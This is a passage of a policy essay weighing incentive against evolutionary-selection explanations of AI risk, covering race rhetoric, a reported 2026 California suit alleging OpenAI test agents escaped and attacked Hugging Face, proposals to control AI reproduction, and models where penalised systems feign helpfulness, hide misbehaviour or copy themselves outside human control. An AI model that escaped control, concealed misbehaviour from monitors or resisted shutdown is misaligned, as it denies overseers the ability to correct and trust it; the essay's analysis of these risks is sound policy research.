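People often appeal to competition for this purpose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials and AI firms who use the language of national security to argue that countries must give up regulation to win. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" by contrasting innovation with "European-style regulations." According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the largest technology companies have promoted a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen likewise called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against AI safety regulation.

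This rhetoric rarely relies on evolutionary claims. It is an incentive argument about what a rival will do if we stop, and it can make an outcome seem as unavoidable as talk of natural selection can. If evolutionary language has a special danger, it is that it may suggest there is nobody to negotiate with, whereas race language at least identifies an opponent.

The language may also help to create the race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. Such a narrative can be inaccurate. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that talk of an AI race partly reflects real changes, such as competition for a limited number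 of skilled researchers. Showing that companies benefit from the race narrative doesn't show that it is false.

Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of essays from a Cambridge University project, whose contributors warn that the arms race framing can become self-fulfilling. This could happen in the earlier game, in which developers prefer to be careful if more than two thirds of their rivals are. A developer who believes that 70 percent of its rivals are careful expects a payoff of 2.8 from being careful and 2.7 from hurrying. If speeches about a race lower its estimate to 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from being careful and 2.6 from hurrying. It will then hurry, even though its rivals have not changed their behavior, and its haste will give them a reason to lower their own estimates.

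If citizens think a technology will arrive whatever they do, they have little reason to debate whether they want it. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that some technologies are unavoidable as an obstacle to democratic control over them. He extends this criticism to "permissionless innovation," the principle that inventors should be free to try things without asking for approval.

Critics of the AI industry can also sound determinist. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* cites an October 2025 video by Senator Bernie Sanders titled "AI could wipe out the working class." People usually give such warnings in the hope that someone will act. Hendrycks does too, so it would be unfair to call him a fatalist for predicting disaster. But a warning can fail if its audience forgets that the prediction was conditional.

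### Does the wording change what people think?

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* provides some experimental evidence on race language. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, researchers showed some respondents one of three short messages about AI and China, and showed the rest none. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Two messages made little difference. The third, about the risks of an arms race, reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. It also made people more likely to think the country could not both invest and cooperate.

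This only weakly supports the fear that talk of a race makes people give up on restraint. The message that changed opinion moved it toward restraint, probably because it described the race as a danger instead of a contest to win. The researchers suggested trying stronger material, such as opinion articles or videos.

Polls also suggest that many Americans do not accept the argument against rules. In Change Research's April 2026 survey, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. The argument may appeal more to Republicans, 54 percent of whom consider it important for the country to be the leader in AI, compared with 34 percent of Democrats (Pew Research Center, 2026). Polls like these can't show how years of hearing about a race have affected people's answers.

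The evidence on blame is less direct and comes from criminal sentencing. In *The Double-Edged Sword* (2012), Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues asked 181 American state judges to sentence an imaginary violent offender diagnosed as a psychopath. Judges who also read testimony about the biological causes of psychopathy gave an average sentence of 12.8 years, compared with 13.9 years from the others. The causal explanation therefore made judges a little more lenient, though the crime was the same.

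The charge that evolutionary language excuses companies is plausible but unproven. None of these studies describes AI in evolutionary terms, and the experiment on race messages does not show an effect on support for regulation or on whom people blame. Researchers could test the charge by giving people the same account of a harmful AI release, varying whether it is attributed to selection, incentives or a named executive's decision, and asking who was responsible.

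### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It seems natural to blame the machines for the attack, since nobody at the company had told them to do it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over two and a half days.

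The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to complete their tasks, yet tested them without the safeguards it builds into its public models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped from the test environment. The company says it discovered the problem only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The Attorney General's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua puts the number OpenAI disclosed publicly at 27. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

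Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He can hold this view and still accept that selection or training shaped the agents. A dog's breeding may explain why it bites, but an owner who knew that it bit people and left the gate open is still to blame. Similarly, the people who decided where to test the agents and how closely to watch them may not have wanted the agents to behave as they did, but they still made those decisions.

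Bonta's office attributes these decisions to a culture that put growth ahead of safety, using an incentive explanation to assign blame. In a suit filed in June, the Florida Attorney General similarly attributes harms from ChatGPT to a "quest to win the AI arms race," treating the race as a motive that counts against OpenAI. Florida also wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, which is one answer to the problem of many hands.

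It is unclear how much the California suit would cost OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people deceived, and a million misled customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to obey court orders about its conduct.

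OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This resembles the tug owners' defense and has the same weakness. If every lab has found that its models misbehave, then reliable models are hard to build and OpenAI may deserve little blame for lacking them. But OpenAI then also had more reason to expect trouble and to make sure its test environment was secure.

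## Do the two descriptions recommend different policies?

The selection and incentive descriptions usually support the same policies, because most rules for AI change both what people choose and what spreads. But they can lead to different advice on how large a fine should be, when a government can safely stop enforcing a rule, and whether AI systems should have legal rights.

Fines, liability for harm, subsidies and agreements between rivals mainly change what actors stand to gain. Licenses, limits on copying, criteria for allocating computing power and government purchasing standards mainly change what can spread. But nearly all of these policies do both to some degree.

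| Instrument | Effect on what actors gain | Effect on what can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and liability | Harmful systems cost their owners more | Firms that keep using them run out of money |
| Subsidies | Careful systems become more profitable | Careful firms can afford to expand |
| Agreements between rivals | Each firm has less to fear from being careful | Little, unless members shut out firms that break the agreement |
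| Licenses | Developers gain by designing systems that will pass | Unlicensed systems stay off the market |
| Procurement standards | Sellers gain by meeting the standard | Firms that win contracts grow |
| Control of copying | Little, unless illegal copying carries a penalty | Unapproved systems cannot multiply |
| Criteria for allocating computing power | Developers gain by meeting the criteria | Systems that meet them run in larger numbers |

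Procurement policy, for example, can work through selection even if no firm changes its behavior. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses a multilevel version of the Price equation. Competition within firms may favor selfish behavior, while competition between firms often favors cooperation.

Suppose two firms each run 100 AI sales agents, of which 80 are honest at firm A and 20 at firm B. Both firms give more work to pushy agents, so after a year the honest share falls to 75 percent at A and 15 percent at B. But if the government buys only from A, and A doubles its number of agents while B stays the same size, the honest share across both firms rises from 50 to 55 percent. If both firms had doubled, the combined share would have fallen to 45 percent. An economist would add that B now has a reason to treat its honest agents better, since doing so might help it win the next contract.

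### One fine and ten firms

A single fine can also work in both ways, at different speeds. Suppose ten firms each gain $100,000 a year by using AI unlawfully, and each can expect to pay $150,000 a year in fines. Six do the calculation and stop at once. The other four carry on from habit and lose $50,000 a year. If they otherwise break even and hold reserves of $200,000, they fail after four years.

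The unlawful use falls by 60 percent at once and stops completely four years later. An economist who assumed that every firm calculates would expect it to end immediately, while someone who relied on elimination alone would expect no change for four years.

The size of the fine matters more when it works by eliminating firms than when it works by changing their choices. An expected fine of $101,000 would still stop the six firms that calculate, but the other four would lose only $1,000 a year and could last for 200 years. With an expected fine of $300,000, those four would fail after one year. A regulator who thinks that firms calculate can set the fine just above the gain, while one who thinks they act from habit needs a much larger fine. Writing to the four firms to explain that the fine exceeds the gain might be cheaper.

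This example assumes that the firms pay their fines in regular amounts. If the same average came from a 15 percent chance each year of a $1 million fine, elimination would depend largely on luck. A firm that acts from habit would gain $100,000 in each year that it wasn't caught, and would fail if it was caught before it had saved enough to pay. About half of such firms would go four years without a fine. About a third would go seven years, and from the eighth year on they could pay the fine and survive.

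A large fine may also fail to deter a calculating firm if the firm can't pay it. A firm that started with $200,000 and gained $100,000 from a year of unlawful use has $300,000 to lose. Fifteen percent of that is $45,000, which is less than the gain. A common answer is to require firms to carry insurance before they can operate. This amounts to a license, although the reason for it is entirely about incentives.

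Elimination also fails if somebody covers the losses. An investor who gave each of the four firms $50,000 a year would keep them in business indefinitely. Investors have covered heavy losses at AI companies, so regulators probably can't rely on fines to drive careless developers out of the market.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks wants to change the goals that developers give AI systems, the mechanisms inside those systems and the institutions around them. He warns that rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. He tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for saving a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. To keep AI systems from taking any single value too far, he suggests a simulated "moral parliament," in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote. Each theory would get delegates in proportion to how likely people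 think it is to be true.

He doesn't think good goals are enough, because a system can behave well during tests and badly the rest of the time. Volkswagen cars did something similar, polluting less when their software detected an emissions test. He therefore also recommends an artificial conscience (a separate module that blocks immoral actions) and automated inspection of neural networks for signs of deception.

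Hendrycks's most unusual proposal is an "AI Leviathan," a group of AI systems and people who would act together against any system that sought too much power. Members would give up some of their power in return for protection, so the proposal uses incentives to stop dangerous systems from spreading. Hendrycks admits that the group would be useless if one system were stronger than all the others combined. It would be catastrophic if the AI systems decided to cooperate against people.

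He would also regulate AI like aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft designs before they enter service, and he reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in 20 years. Aviation rules often followed crashes, but he wants AI rules to come before a disaster.

Requiring approval before release may only delay the problem if customers still prefer dangerous systems. Suppose 10 of 100 equally popular AI systems are dangerous, and a test keeps 8 of the 10 off the market. If use of the other two grows by 20 percent a year relative to use of the safe systems, dangerous systems will regain their original share in about nine years.

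Annual tests would work better. They would need to remove only a sixth of dangerous deployments each year to cancel the 20 percent growth. But the deployments that remain will be the ones the tests tend to miss, so the tests will probably become less effective. Making developers pay for the harm would reduce the growth itself.

### Central control of AI reproduction

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, proposes restricting the replication of AI systems, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. In its summary, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research states the main recommendation more strongly, saying that AI reproduction must remain under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete," because imperfect control will favor whatever can escape it.

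*Robot Evolution* similarly proposed that evolving robots reproduce only at one or a few centers, where people could count them, limit daily production, test them before release and shut the process down with a "kill switch." This seems feasible for robots, which need parts and assembly equipment. An AI model needs only a computer with enough memory, and people have already downloaded many models with public weights, so recovering every copy would be very hard. Boudry notes in Quillette that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

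I think imperfect control can still be worthwhile, so these difficulties don't rule out the proposal. Doctors use antibiotics even though bacteria evolve resistance, because the drugs save lives in the meantime and careful use can slow resistance.

Rana and Singh say the policy implications of evolvable AI remain "underspecified," and they suggest more practical rules. Developers of high-impact AI agents would have to keep lineage records, which track changes to an agent's prompts, memory, tools and merged models. No agent could obtain cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that people could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance. A regulator could check compliance at a particular company, but not on an unknown person's computer.

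A central authority that decided which AI systems could reproduce would also have great power, including a large influence on the values and political opinions those systems spread. Hendrycks warns that a repressive regime could build its own values into a powerful AI system and use it to watch the public, which could make the regime's rule nearly impossible to reverse.

Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, defend early action with the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, policy should address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. But a permanent tyranny is also among the worst possible outcomes, so this rule doesn't clearly favor central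 control. The principle also covers only cost-effective measures, and it is unclear whether absolute control is one of them.

### Rewarding AI systems that help people

People could also influence which AI systems spread by supporting the helpful ones. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao study this in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, whose model has people restoring AI systems after a shared failure. A helpful system spends a share *c* of its resources on serving people, and a self-directed one spends nothing on them.

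In each round there is a probability *p* that a failure strikes a whole lineage. People then restore a helpful system with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their support. The lineage may also be able to repair itself, and *a* is its capacity to do so as a fraction of what people can provide. If people offer only repairs and *s* is above one half, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one whose systems act helpfully this share of the time:

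*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term reflects the value of helping as insurance, which is greater when failures are common and helping slows growth only a little. A lineage that never helped and couldn't repair itself would die out at the first failure if people targeted their support perfectly. One that always helped would lose some growth in every round, so a mixture can grow faster than either. The second term reflects what self-directed systems can get without helping, either because people support them by mistake or because they repair themselves.

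With a 5 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent cost of helping, the formula gives these shares of helpful behavior:

| Accuracy of human support | No self-repair | Self-repair at 20% of human capacity | Self-repair at 40% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If accuracy is below about 74 percent, selection favors AI systems that give no help at all, even when they depend entirely on people for repairs. If the systems can do for themselves more than about 53 percent of what people can do for them, even perfect accuracy will not keep them helpful.

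AI systems could pass this limit by putting resources into repairing themselves, or by becoming so numerous that each gets less human support. Suppose their combined capacity for self-repair starts at 20 percent of what people provide. If the number of systems triples while people's total capacity stays the same, that figure rises to 60 percent. Hendrycks suggests making AI systems depend on people to propagate, but he expects evolutionary pressure to eventually produce systems that get around this.

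Rewards in ordinary times could keep AI systems helpful without relying on failures. If evaluations are perfectly accurate, a reward worth 10 percent of a system's resources offsets what it loses by helping. At 90 percent accuracy, the reward has to be 12.5 percent, because some rewards go to self-directed systems. At 60 percent accuracy, it has to be 50 percent. A government that subsidized helpful AI would therefore save money by evaluating systems accurately.

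AI may be somewhat helpful but still not helpful enough for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. Lo and Zhao ran one version of their model 1,000 times with the same starting conditions but different timings of failures. In 52 percent of the runs, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth.

### When stronger penalties backfire

Governments might prefer to punish self-directed systems. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that removes part of the offspring of any AI system that evaluators judge to be self-directed. The evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time. Some self-directed systems use 15 percent of their resources to appear helpful, and others use 20 percent to copy themselves outside human control. Both kinds avoid the penalty. The table compares each kind's growth with that of a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

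| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Helpful | Apparently helpful | Escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A smaller penalty doesn't offset the disadvantage of helping, and a larger one hurts helpful systems so much when evaluators misjudge them that pretending becomes the better strategy.

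Better evaluation widens this range. If evaluators were wrong only 5 percent of the time, helpful systems would grow fastest even under the maximum penalty, but at 30 percent no penalty would work. Raising the cost of appearing helpful would also help. If it rose from 15 to 20 percent, the maximum penalty would again favor helpful systems.

There is some evidence of this effect in current AI. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized models when their written reasoning showed misbehavior. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping it.

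An economist could give the same warning about companies. If auditors often fail honest companies and penalties are severe, companies will spend money on impressing auditors. So the selection account doesn't lead to a different policy here, though Lo and Zhao show the problem can arise even if no AI system intends to deceive anyone. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and their model leaves out strategic planning by AI systems and the companies that deploy them.

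### Liability, licensing and procurement in late 2026

Existing laws mostly combine the two kinds of effect, but in different proportions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A fine that large could put a small firm out of business, but the law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law can work on these developers only by changing their choices, and bad publicity may matter more to them than the fine.

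The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people harmed by a defective system can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. This addresses firms' disregard for harm to others. The directive is less useful when victims can't tell that an AI system caused their loss, although courts can sometimes presume a defect if the technology makes it too hard to prove.

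The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission both kinds of power over general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and can ask it to withdraw a model from the market.

Procurement rules don't necessarily select for safety. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives developers a reason to change how their models answer political questions. Those changes may also reach private customers if developers sell the same models to them. The order illustrates how much influence a large buyer can have and why people worry about who sets the criteria.

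Congress has considered much broader rules. Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the measures would require developers of advanced AI to disclose information, report incidents and undergo outside audits. Audits could provide the accurate information that both penalties and rewards depend on, though they don't directly stop anything from spreading.

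Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the government block unsafe models. The duty of care changes how much a company can expect to pay for carelessness, while the power to block models prevents some of them from spreading, no matter how much the company is willing to pay. The draft would also override state AI laws, so companies might face a stronger federal rule but fewer regulators.

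A bipartisan House bill would apply after an AI model is released. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order might work well for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, but it would be much harder to enforce on copies that other people had downloaded.

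The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act goes further. Developers would need permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The department's head would define that term and have full access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten. The permits would limit which systems exist, the prison terms would deter people from breaking the rules, and the bans would remove those who broke them anyway.

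It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill. The threat of prison would give developers a strong reason to hide their work or claim it was not "advanced." Inspecting their computers would make hiding harder, so the inspections might matter more than the length of the prison terms. But the bill would put a great deal of power in one office. The Paris Call avoids this danger by relying on promises, but it does little about developers that refuse to make them.

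### When the recommendations differ

The choice of description matters when a government considers ending a rule. If firms behave well only because of a fine, those that calculate their interests will return to their old behavior soon after the fine ends. A government that thinks mainly about incentives might therefore watch for a year or two after ending the rule and, if nothing changes, conclude that it no longer needs the rule.

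Selection can take much longer to undo the effects of a rule. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations after controls on their reproduction had ended. During the first human generation, which included 50 generations of AI, the average share of helpful behavior stayed at 87 percent or more in all three cases. Yet the long-run shares were 48, 38 and 20 percent, and in the example 20 percent was too low for people to survive. Good behavior soon after controls end is therefore weak evidence that AI systems will remain helpful, and the government should keep testing them for much longer.

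The two descriptions can also lead to different rules about how many AI systems a country should use. Competition authorities usually want several sellers so that prices stay low. Ten firms that built their products on the same model might satisfy this aim by competing fiercely on price, but a hidden fault in the model would be in all ten products. Selection language draws attention to lineages, which suggests that a government should buy systems with different origins, even if this costs more. This concern with lineages is also a reason to be wary of a central authority that approves only one or two designs.

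The two descriptions differ more clearly in the policies they recommend for a program that copies itself without an owner, because no fine can deter it. Incentives still matter before the program escapes, when liability can make developers more careful, and afterward, for companies whose computers it uses. But removing the program requires finding and deleting its copies. A government that relied only on liability would have nobody to sue if the developer was unknown or bankrupt.

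The sharpest disagreement is about legal rights for AI. Hendrycks opposes granting them in the next several decades because they would limit people's control over which AI systems spread. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with their own goals should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for some harms. They reason that an AI system without such rights may have little to lose by fighting people who could switch it off or change its goals, and that granting the rights could let it gain more from continuing to trade with people than from a conflict.

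This is a good argument about a particular AI system that has something to gain from trade, but it is less informative about which systems will multiply. Suppose two AI systems each earn $1 million a year, and a computer that can run another copy costs $100,000. One system spends everything it earns on copies and the other spends a tenth. After a year the first has ten new copies and the second has one, though both have kept every contract. Property rights would then favor systems that want to reproduce, even if they also gave every system a reason to keep the peace.

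The law might be able to keep some of the benefits of trade without this effect. For example, it could let an AI system make contracts and spend its earnings, but require human approval for each new copy. This requirement would also have to cover copies made by other AI systems, because otherwise a system could hire one to copy it.
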